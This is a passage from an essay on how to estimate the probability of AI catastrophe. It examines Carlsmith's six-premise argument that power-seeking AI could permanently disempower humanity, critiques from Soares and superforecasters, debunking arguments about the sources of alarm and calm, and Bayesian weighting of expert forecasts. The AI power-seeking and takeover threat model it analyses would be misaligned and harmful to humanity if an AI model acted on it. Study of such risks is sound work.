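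|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| 5. They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 30% |
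| 6. This drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| All six | 5.1% | 12.7% | 1.6% |

Few people can tell whether they are 40% or 50% confident in a claim about AI, but small errors in the same direction across the premises can change the overall estimate almost eightfold. Changing one premise has less effect. For example, raising only premise 5 to 50% would give an overall estimate of 6.4%.

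Carlsmith knew his result was unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report putting his estimate above 10%, without giving reasons there. In a 2023 essay, he explained that he had soon come to think 5% was too low. Since he gave a 65% chance that people would build the AI systems the report considered, his 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. He expected to be much more worried than that if he faced machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion. He therefore rejected the figure he got by multiplying the probabilities of separate premises, because it conflicted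 with his overall judgment.

The same essay gives reasons to distrust gut feelings about AI. For years Carlsmith found the arguments strong, but the danger didn't feel real to him, and he took that lack of feeling as a reason for doubt. Then new language models shocked him at a gut level, although he had explicitly expected AI to improve quickly. He concluded that his gut feelings hadn't reflected things he already knew, and he now gives his gut scepticism less weight. His example shows that an overall judgment can depend heavily on how concretely someone imagines the situation.

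### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply the probabilities of many steps usually get answers that are too low. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 1.6% overall. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the prediction-market figure was 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the market figure required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Either figure might have sounded overconfident by itself.

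Yudkowsky identified three mistakes:

- People don't raise the probability of later steps enough when they assume that the earlier ones have happened.
- They treat every step as necessary when there may be other ways to reach the same result.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra step lowers the total.

The first mistake, treating the steps as independent, can produce a large error. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is very hard. If it is, each of three steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step's overall probability is therefore 50%, so someone who treats the steps as independent gets 0.5³ = 12.5%. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%. If the first step happens, that is evidence that alignment is very hard, which raises the second step's probability to 82%. If both happen, the third has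 an 89% chance.

The multiplication rule is correct, and the mistakes are in the numbers people put into it. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, agreed that people can misuse the method, even though Yudkowsky had used as an especially bad example Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (preserving bodies for later revival) will work.

Soares made a similar criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between these, so Soares suspected that it came mostly from the method.

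Carlsmith had tried to check for this by reducing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%, which suggests that the number of steps was not the main cause. But he admitted that the check was weak, since he was used to thinking about the original six premises.

Soares tested the effect on himself. He got a 77% chance of catastrophe using the three premises and 69% using the six, and he thought both were too low. Adding premises lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was on guard against the problem.

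An estimate built from many premises doesn't have to be low. In 2026, Robins estimated the probability of doom at 42.22% using a list of eleven claims compiled by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk. According to Shapira, anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of these claims, such as that advanced AI isn't coming soon or that it will spare us. Giving each claim a 50% chance would have put the probability of doom at about 1 in 2,000. Robins's estimate was much higher because he thought several of the claims were very implausible. It amounts to rejecting each one with about 92% confidence on average.

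### A chain or a list of routes

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had described catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen, but had never described survival that way. He thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

The choice matters a great deal for someone with no firm views. Suppose a person gives 50% to every claim about AI they hear, and treats the claims as independent. They could describe the same event in two ways:

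- **As a chain.** People build highly capable AI, it seeks power, and nobody stops it. All three must happen, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.5³ = 12.5%.
- **As a list of routes.** People have too little time to prepare, alignment is too hard, or researchers are too careless. Any one is enough, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

Someone who assigns 50% to every claim will put the probability of catastrophe at 12.5% if it is described as a chain of three necessary steps, but at 87.5% if it is described as the result of any of three independent routes. Both answers can't be right. If the probability is 12.5%, the three routes must average about 4% each. If it is 87.5%, the three steps must average about 96%. Describing the event both ways therefore shows that the person can't keep assigning 50% to every claim.

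Soares gave an example in which survival needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would leave a 22.5% chance of survival, though these weren't his own figures. Carlsmith replied that survival might not require all three. For example, researchers who weren't very competent might still solve an easy problem.

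Carlsmith argued that events differ in how many things they require. You would multiply probabilities to estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, for example. He thought the argument about AI also contains separate steps, since someone has to build the systems and people then have to lose control of them. Multiplying suits those steps because nearly every story about AI taking power includes them. Listing alternatives works better within a step, such as the different ways a company might end up using a dangerous system.

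*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the same error can work in the opposite direction, making an estimate too high when it is built from a list of routes to catastrophe. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one is just under 10%, but someone who rounds each chance up to 5% gets about 40%.

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) lists some things that must go right, including a strategy for deploying advanced AI without letting anyone destroy the world, a solution to alignment, and organisations able to use both safely. Soares put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, but he added that his real models were more subtle and "less articulate". Because his estimate didn't come from the list, refuting one item on it may leave the estimate unchanged.

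The forecaster Eli Lifland made a different criticism of Carlsmith's framing in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He wrote that the report is mostly about avoiding a catastrophe, when people should be asking how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If the world gets to 2070 without a catastrophe but still can't control its AI systems, Carlsmith's calculation counts that as a good outcome.

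### Experiments on breaking questions down

Psychologists have found that how people divide up a question changes their answer. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with some of the main branches removed. They should have put about 47% under "other", which now had to cover the missing causes, but they put only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

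Someone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe by listing routes to it will probably give too little weight to routes that aren't on the list. People who list the ways humanity could respond to dangerous AI will leave some out as well, so this problem doesn't favor pessimists.

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event. Describing an event in more detail usually makes it seem more probable. Students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so splitting the question made the estimate more accurate. But it also raised the estimate for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was about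 8%.

Forecasters tend to give an event a higher probability when they split it into alternative ways it could happen, and a lower one when they split it into steps. They can't correct for this without knowing how they divided the question, and more detail doesn't always make an estimate more accurate.

In a 2001 review of the research, the psychologist Donald MacGregor concluded that breaking a question down helps most when people are very uncertain about the total and know more about its parts. For example, someone who has no idea how much of a product a country buys may know the country's population and roughly how much each person uses.

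Forecasters are uncertain about AI catastrophe, but they don't know every part of the question better than the whole. They have data on how quickly AI improves, which bears on Carlsmith's first premise, but none on whether systems that had done $1 trillion of damage would go on to take power from everyone. MacGregor also recommended breaking a question down in several ways, which would show how much the answer depends on the breakdown chosen.

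### Arguing about one premise at a time

The main benefit of separate premises is that people can find out where they disagree. Soares told Carlsmith that very few AI systems would be able to do $1 trillion of damage but unable to kill everyone, so premise 5 should be much more probable once premise 4 is true. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering a higher figure for premise 5. Raising it from 40% to 80% would by itself raise his total from 5% to about 10%. If he had published only the total, Soares could have told him that it was too low but not which of his assumptions to change.

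Researchers can also examine the evidence for each premise separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with claims that researchers can investigate, such as whether AI systems will know if they are in training or in use. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises mathematical results that people cite to show that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. If he is right, people who relied on those results should lower their probability for premise 4, though the premise could still be true.

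Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked some of them to review Carlsmith's report and forecast each premise. Carlsmith (2023) reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table gives the superforecasters' median for each premise beside the figures from Carlsmith's original report and from Soares.

| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Soares |
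|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Affordable to build | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.2% | 5.1% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They expected people to build the AI systems he described, and thought it more likely than he did that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. Their overall estimate differed from his mainly because they expected people to contain the damage, which a comparison of the totals alone would not have shown.

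They also gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith thought this was largely an ethical question and saw less reason to defer to them on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates to 0.5%.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the forecasters' estimates, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him. But he noted that successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in weighing considerations, which is hard to argue about. If so, some of their skill is tacit and may not show in their reviews. A forecaster's estimates for separate premises can show which step they doubt without showing why.

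### Conditional trees

Carlsmith's method counts only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. A conditional tree avoids this by asking for the probability of catastrophe both if an event happens and if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI system will do $1 trillion of damage by 2035, a 50% chance of catastrophe if that happens, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability of catastrophe should be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%. If they had given an overall estimate of 10%, they would need to change at least one of their numbers.

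In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute used such trees to look for useful questions about AI risk. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would affect their own probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were, on average, about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

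"Informative" here means that the forecasters expected to change their minds more, and only eight forecasters made that judgment. The study shows that people can find questions that matter to a long-term forecast, but it doesn't show that working through a tree makes the forecast more accurate.

### When the two numbers disagree

A forecaster's direct estimate for an argument can be far from the product of the probabilities they give its premises. The superforecasters' direct estimate for Carlsmith's whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the premises. Part of this gap may come from how Good Judgment combined the answers. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first gives 20% and 90%, the second 90% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, which makes a product of 4%. But the individual products are 18%, 18% and 4%,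 so the median direct estimate would be 18% even if each person were perfectly consistent.

Good Judgment's survey therefore also asked the forecasters whether the product of their probabilities for the separate premises differed significantly from the figure they would have given directly, and in which direction. Anyone who gives a p(doom) should make the same comparison. If the two numbers differ, at least one is wrong, but the gap alone doesn't show which.

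Consider a forecaster who feels that the probability of catastrophe is 60% but gets 20% from premises. They give an 80% chance that people will build highly capable AI, a 50% chance that it will then seek power, and a 50% chance that nobody will stop it. They should first check that both numbers cover the same event and the same period. Then they can work out what would have to be true for 60% to be right:

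- If the chain is complete, the last two premises must multiply to 75%, which means about 87% each. The forecaster should imagine that the AI already exists and ask whether 87% seems right in that situation.
- If the premises are right, the other 40 points must come from other routes, such as people using AI to make a virus. The chain fails in 80 of 100 futures, and in 20 of those nobody builds highly capable AI. If those 20 are safe, two-thirds of the other 60 must end in catastrophe some other way.

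If the first answer convinces them, the product was too low. If neither does, they have a reason to lower the 60%, though not necessarily all the way to 20%, because their intuition might reflect something that neither question mentions. They should also check whether the premises include anything their overall estimate might have left out. For instance, they may have pictured the AI's actions vividly and hardly thought about how governments would respond.

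People have resolved such gaps by moving their estimates up or down. Carlsmith raised his estimate above the product of his premises' probabilities. In 2025, Robins's eleven claims gave 37.5%, which seemed far too high to him. He cut it to 3.38%, partly because earlier prophecies of the end of the world had failed and partly because he trusted AI developers and officials to notice real danger. A year later he called the cut a mistake and dropped both corrections.

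He kept a third, moving his estimate toward that of superforecasters, whose median probability that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. In 2026 he weighted their figure at 60% and his own 42.22% at 40%, which gives 17.42%. He admitted that the weight was largely arbitrary. If he had weighted their figure at 80%, as he did the year before, he would have got about 9%. His final number therefore depends almost as much on one unexplained judgment about the superforecasters as on the eleven claims.

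If the forecaster with the 60% estimate can't explain why the two estimates differ, they should report both, along with the premises. The listener then knows that the 40-point difference depends on an unexplained intuition.

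## Explaining where an intuition came from, and whether that discredits it

If 40 percentage points of an estimate depend on an unexplained intuition, a listener may supply their own explanation for it. Sceptics say that people who expect AI to kill everyone grew up on films about killer robots, or joined a movement that rewards alarm. Pessimists say that people at AI companies stay calm because their salaries depend on it. Both sides try to discredit a belief by pointing to its cause, and philosophers have worked out some of the conditions under which that is fair.

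### How debunking arguments work

Philosophers call these debunking arguments. According to Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, they appear in debates about morality, religion, mathematics, color, free will and much else. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the steps:

1. Some factor explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That factor is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people toward the truth about the subject.
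3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

The simplest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once they remember how they got the belief, they can't reasonably keep it. Kahane also mentions a mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) gives the best-known example in moral philosophy. People in very different cultures think that they have reason to survive and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Street attributes this to natural selection, since creatures with the opposite tendencies left fewer descendants. Her explanation is a problem for philosophers who think that truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. They could say that natural selection had nothing to do with those truths, but then most of our values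 are probably off track. Or they could say that it favored ancestors who could grasp those truths, but Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. She avoids the problem by holding that truths about value do depend on our attitudes. She also warns that her evolutionary story is speculative, and that her conclusion holds only if the story is roughly right.

Street answers the evolutionary challenge to moral beliefs by holding that moral truth depends on our values. Forecasters can't give that answer, because whether AI kills everyone doesn't depend on anyone's values. But a fear is easier to connect with the truth than a moral belief is. If people evolved to fear snakes because snakes killed some of their ancestors, the fear is closely related to real danger. A critic who traces a forecaster's alarm to an ancient fear of powerful rivals still has to show that this fear misleads people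 about machines.

Kahane argues that an off-track cause discredits a belief only if nothing that does lead toward the truth also shaped it. He cites the suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease first interested Marx in the subject, he may then have found good reasons for his view, and critics would have to answer them. Kahane adds that debunking a belief shows that someone isn't justified in holding it, not that it is false, and that people on both sides of a dispute may hold debunkable beliefs. Debunking every pessimist's belief about AI would therefore not show that AI is safe.

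### When a cause should lower confidence

Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Srinivasan (2015) points out in *The Archimedean Urge* that she believes Paris is the capital of France only because someone taught her so, and that this gives her no reason to doubt it. If it did, nobody would know anything, including the facts about people's upbringing that debunkers rely on.

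A common test for whether a belief's cause discredits it is to ask whether you would still hold the belief if it were false. The doting mother fails this test because she would. Srinivasan explains why many philosophers reject it as a strict requirement for knowledge. A brain in a vat that received false experiences would still believe it wasn't one, so by this test nobody knows that they aren't a brain in a vat.

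The test works better as a question about evidence, and for forecasts the evidence has to be in the present. A feeling today can't respond to an event in 2040, but it can respond to present facts that affect how likely the event is, such as how hard alignment is. A pessimist should ask whether catastrophe would seem just as likely to them if alignment were easy, and an optimist whether they would feel just as calm if it were nearly impossible. If the answer is yes, the feeling isn't evidence either way.

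*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He was later disturbed to notice that philosophers of his generation from Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments.

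Vavova's account of when to worry starts with an imaginary experiment. You read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill old people. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to push half of the participants toward a particular reading of the data, and won't say whether you were one of them. You can't reply that pets do help and that you were lucky to be in the other half. But the experimenters needn't doubt their own beliefs merely because someone might have secretly manipulated them too, since, unlike you, they have no evidence that they are probably wrong.

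Vavova concludes that you should lower your confidence to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken, and that this reason must be independent of the disputed belief and the arguments for it. On this view, Cohen should worry if he thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at philosophy, but could worry less if he had learned that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic and that their students tended to copy them.

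White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more doubtful that such discoveries have any force of their own. Vavova takes White to think that Cohen's real problem is that equally able people disagree with him. She replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into agreeing, people would still have reason to doubt their beliefs.

Vavova gives no formula for the size of the change, but a simple case illustrates it. Suppose a forecaster put the probability of catastrophe at 10% until a growing sense of alarm raised their estimate to 60%. They then find reason to think there is a 50% chance that they caught the alarm from colleagues and would have felt it whatever the facts were. Their estimate should fall to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. If that chance is only one in ten, their estimate should fall to 55%.

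Extreme estimates are more sensitive to doubts about where they came from. Someone who went from 10% to 1% after joining an AI company, and who sees a one in ten chance that the job alone explains the change, should move back to 1.9%, almost double their current estimate. A forecaster at 99% with the same doubt about their alarm should fall to about 90%, which raises their probability of survival from 1% to about 10%.

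Srinivasan is more pessimistic than Vavova about applying such principles neutrally. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019), she imagines a critic who says that she is a feminist only because of a leftist education. She would answer that her views come from reflecting on women's experiences, not simply from believing what she was taught. The critic would say that this answer already assumes feminism is true. An alarmed AI researcher could likewise say that they read and understood the experiments, and a sceptic could reply that calling this understanding already assumes the alarm is justified.

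Srinivasan also argues that debunkers undermine themselves, because their ideas about what justifies a belief depend on their own education. She doesn't think this removes the worry, since anyone who rejects the debunker has to assume they were lucky in where their beliefs came from. With AI, people can partly check whether they were lucky, because some of the beliefs a forecaster picked up from their group are about how fast AI will improve or which safety methods will fail.

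### Proposed causes of doom

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books on robotics and AI repeat a pattern from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a corrupt world soon gives way to a perfect one. He was writing mainly about people who looked forward to that change, so his explanation fits technological optimists at least as well as pessimists.

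A resemblance is also weak evidence of a cause. Xenophanes, an early Greek philosopher, joked that if horses could paint, they would give their gods the bodies of horses. Srinivasan points out that the Greek gods might have looked human all the same. To show that religious stories cause fear of AI, someone would have to find that people who grew up with them worry more about AI than equally informed people who didn't. Such a finding should greatly affect a forecaster who has only an image of the end of the world, but hardly affect one who can describe how AI would escape control.

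*Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". *Does AI Dream of Domination?* (2025) makes a similar charge, of anthropomorphic bias, in response to Hinton's warnings. Projection can't explain all of Hinton's worry, since he also fears that people will use AI as a weapon, and people do have hostile motives.

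Pinker argues against the fear of AI as well as diagnosing it. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he compares it with a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks the mistake is to confuse intelligence, which finds ways to reach goals, with the goals themselves.

Many pessimists agree that a system can be very intelligent and have almost any goal. They worry because almost any goal would give such a system a reason to gather resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, one admirer of Pinker's books was saddened that he had debated the subject for years without showing that he knew this idea. Another commenter suggested that he may not have come across it, since good introductions were scarce.

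Pinker's diagnosis of projection applies to people who picture AI as a tyrant, but not to those whose worry comes from instrumental convergence. Forecasters can find out which group they are in by imagining a system with no pride, anger or wish to dominate. If the alarm fades, projection was probably causing much of it. Optimists can project too, for instance by expecting a superintelligence to be as patient and polite as the chatbot they use every day.

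People who work in AI safety are a self-selected group, because those who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to enter the field. Suppose 1,000 students hear the arguments and 100 are convinced. If 60% of the convinced students and 5% of the others take jobs in the field, it gains 60 convinced people and 45 unconvinced ones. About 57% of the recruits are then convinced, compared with 10% of the students who heard the arguments.

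Kahane reports a similar point by the philosopher Tim Mulgan about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked. Philosophers widely agree that the example refutes the view that only pleasure matters. But many undergraduates are unconvinced, and Mulgan thinks few of them go on to become philosophers.

AI safety almost certainly selects for people who already think the subject matters, since few others apply for safety fellowships. This is a good reason to discount agreement within the field, but it doesn't show that any one member's intuition has a bad cause. Each member should still take into account how many people heard the same arguments and weren't convinced. AI companies similarly end up with calmer staff when alarmed employees leave. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the average level of worry among its staff presumably fell slightly,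 although nobody there had changed their mind.

Kahane lists pessimism alongside vanity and self-interest as things that distort beliefs. A listener can check for pessimism by asking the forecaster about other dangers. Someone who also expected disaster from several earlier technologies is probably pessimistic by temperament. Yudkowsky's early forecast that nanotechnology would cause extinction is slight evidence that temperament explains his alarm about AI. If a forecaster is relaxed about pandemics and nuclear war, temperament explains little of their alarm about AI. An optimist's past forecasts deserve the same check, since some people play down every danger.

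People who work with colleagues alarmed about AI may lose standing if they sound complacent, and they hear more new arguments for concern than against it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised worries of this kind in 2023, when he explained why he doubted very high estimates of AI risk. Such pressure is plausible in any group that shares a cause, but its size is unclear. Forecasters can estimate its effect on themselves by comparing their views before joining the group, after joining, and during any long period away.

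### Proposed causes of calm

Staff and investors at AI companies have a lot to lose if people decide that the companies' products are too dangerous to build. Money can affect conclusions in other fields, as in the cancer drug studies that Goldman cites. But pay is probably not the main explanation for sceptical views of AI risk. Academics, who usually have less money at stake, were almost as sceptical as industry researchers in Field's survey, and some staff at AI companies, such as Hubinger, give high estimates of the risk. Pay can also bias people towards alarm, because people who work for AI safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is real.

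In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport claims that the leading AI companies have "ideological commitments to superintelligence" that make them incapable of reform. He was appalled that Anthropic employees implied they would risk catastrophe to realize their vision. If he is right about the companies, that is a reason to let someone else supervise them. It is little help in judging whether the employees' estimates of the risk are too high or too low, because belief in superintelligence could make someone expect wonders, disaster or both.

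People find it hard to imagine what has never happened, which can make an AI catastrophe feel unlikely. Carlsmith accepted the arguments for years without feeling the danger, which is good evidence that this difficulty affects at least some people. It also gives the clearest result under the one-line test. Nobody alive has lived through a human extinction, and that would be true even if one were coming next year, so people's everyday sense that the world will carry on would feel much the same either way. That makes the feeling close to worthless as evidence about extinction, but discounting it doesn't raise the probability above what other evidence supports.

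Hanania, who asked which experts to trust on AI doom, is open about his own case in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. He already knew two of the smartest "anti-doomers" before he began looking into the question, and he says talking with them shifted his views quite a bit. If he had known Yudkowsky and Soares instead, he might have moved the other way. He can still defend himself better than Cohen could, because he published his exchange with Pinker, and readers can judge whether Pinker's arguments should have persuaded him.

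### Why unstated grounds are more exposed

The people who complained about Pinker think he should have answered their belief instead of explaining it away. An AI executive could make the same complaint about critics who mention only the executive's shares in the company. Both complaints are fair when the believer has given reasons. Carlsmith, for example, worked for a foundation that funds research on AI risk, which might have influenced him. But Soares and the superforecasters could still examine his six premises one at a time, and anything they found right or wrong with a premise would hold regardless of why he wrote it.

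Someone who offers only an intuition can't object that a listener should address their reasons instead of asking where the belief came from. If a person says that catastrophe just seems 60% likely, there is no premise to check, so a listener can judge the intuition only by its record and its origin. Intuitions about AI catastrophe have no direct record, so the most relevant question left is where they came from.

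Stating the reasons for an estimate only partly protects it from doubts about where it came from. Kahane observes that people eventually run out of reasons and rely on intuition. Carlsmith's 40% probability that humanity permanently loses power was a judgment, and a critic can ask whether his mood or his employer affected it. But the critic is then disputing one number, and can see how much a different number would change the overall probability.

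A forecaster who has explicit premises as well as an intuition has something to fall back on if a critic debunks the intuition. Suppose their overall feeling is that the probability of catastrophe is 60%, while their premises support 20%. If they decide that the feeling is worthless, they can use 20%. If they think there is an even chance that it is worthless, 40% is reasonable. A forecaster with no premises has to return to whatever probability they held before the feeling arose, which they may not remember.

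A suspicious cause is often too weak a reason to give up a belief but still a reason to re-examine it. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) calls these "gray cases". A forecaster who notices that their alarm began in the month they joined a safety group is probably in one. They could read the best opposing arguments, or ask someone outside the group to choose which ones to read.

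An intuition's history can also count in its favor. Srinivasan notes that her belief that she is in a lecture hall comes from seeing the hall, which supports the belief. A chicken sexer's training likewise supports their judgments. A forecaster who can't state their reasons can still describe how they came to feel as they do: what they were reading or working on when catastrophe first seemed likely, what they had thought before, who they spent time with, and whether the feeling changed when they changed jobs. Someone whose alarm grew during years of testing AI systems, while their employer and friends were all calm, has a much better history than someone who became alarmed a few weeks after moving in with alarmed people. Similarly, a forecaster who stayed calm among pessimists has a better history than a calm forecaster who has never met any.

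## How far to move on an estimate whose grounds cannot be inspected

Learning how a forecaster became alarmed can make a listener trust an unexplained estimate of 60% more or less, but a listener who started at 10% still has to settle on a new number. Researchers who studied this problem in the 1970s suggested treating the forecaster's number as evidence and working out how strong that evidence is.

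### Treating the number as evidence

Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented what he called the first theory of consulting experts that fully fits the view of probability as a degree of belief. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compared a person who estimates probabilities to a measuring instrument such as a ruler. In their "external approach", the listener asks how likely the expert would be to give this number if the event were going to happen, and how likely if it weren't, then applies Bayes' rule.

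Suppose a listener whose credence in catastrophe is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, hears a forecaster say 60%. The listener thinks the forecaster would say this in 70% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 10% of the others. The statement is then seven times as probable if a catastrophe is coming, so the odds become 7 to 9 and the listener's credence rises to about 44%. If the listener instead thinks the forecaster would say 60% in half of the safe futures, the statement is only 1.4 times as probable. The odds become 1.4 to 9, and the listener's credence rises to about 13%.

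| Chance of saying 60% if a catastrophe is coming | Chance of saying 60% if not (false-alarm rate) | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 14 | 61% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 70% | 10% | 7 | 44% |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 13% |
| 70% | 70% | 1 | 10% |

The false-alarm rate matters most. If it is 50%, the listener can't justify going above 18%, even if the forecaster would never miss a coming catastrophe. Moving to 60% requires a false-alarm rate of about 5%, or a little over 7% if the forecaster would never miss one.

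Someone can be good at noticing a danger and bad at ruling one out. Lindley and colleagues point out that a doctor may recognise appendicitis more easily than other causes of abdominal pain. A pessimist about AI might likewise never overlook a real threat but often see one that isn't there.

The same method applies to reassuring forecasts. Suppose an executive puts the risk at 1%, and the listener thinks the executive would give that figure in 60% of safe futures and 30% of those that end in catastrophe. The listener should lower their estimate from 10% to about 5%. If the executive would say 1% in either case, perhaps because the company's lawyers insist on it, the listener should stay at 10%.

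A listener's new estimate doesn't always belong between their old one and the expert's. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, a listener who starts at 50% consults an expert who tends to be too cautious. When the expert says 67%, the listener should move to 75%, because even moderate confidence from a cautious person is strong evidence. Under the same assumptions, a listener who starts at 10% and hears a forecaster say 60% should move only to about 18%.

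*Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), which builds on Morris's theory, gives a rule for using a well-calibrated expert's estimate of a quantity such as a cost. The listener multiplies the expert's probabilities by their own and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event, if the expert says 60% and the listener starts at 10%, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the event and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 against it, so the listener would move to 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14%.

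A listener should adopt a forecaster's 60% estimate if they believe that, given everything the listener knows, events of this kind that the forecaster rates at 60% happen 60% of the time. A badly calibrated forecaster can still be useful. If it rains on only half the days when a weather forecaster gives a two-thirds chance of rain, listeners can learn to treat "two-thirds" as "half". But they need many forecasts to learn this, and for AI catastrophe there is only one.

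### Estimating the false-alarm rate

Nobody can count how often a forecaster would be alarmed in futures where AI turns out to be safe, so the listener has to estimate it. The obvious place to start is the forecaster's record of warnings about smaller problems.

Other people could also test the forecaster by handing over twenty AI systems, ten with a planted, hidden fault and ten without, and asking which ones seem dangerous. If the forecaster flags nine of the faulty systems and eight of the others, the false-alarm rate is 80%. The test covers only faults that people know how to plant, so a good result would be weaker evidence about systems far more advanced than today's.

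A listener can also check how a forecaster has responded to good news, by looking up old statements or asking which result in the past two years made the forecaster less worried. If their p(doom) has risen after every disturbing experiment and never fallen after an encouraging one, it would probably have reached 60% in a safe world too. Likewise, an optimist should be able to name a result that made them more worried.

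Listeners sometimes try to use other experts' opinions to judge how reliable an estimate is. Suppose half of the researchers who know the same facts give a figure like 60%. This suggests a false-alarm rate of 50% if no catastrophe is coming, but it also suggests a detection rate of 50% if one is, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who already knows how the researchers divide therefore learns nothing from hearing that one of them is alarmed, unless they have a reason to think that this one judges better than the rest.

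### Ten forecasters from one circle

Goldman's warning about experts who repeat one another also applies to close circles of forecasters, whose members tend to be either all alarmed or all calm.

Suppose a circle of ten forecasters would become alarmed in 70% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 50% of the others. In an alarmed circle, 90% of the members say 60%, and in a calm one only 10% do. A listener who hears from one member should reason as follows:

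- If a catastrophe is coming, the chance that this member says 60% is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%.
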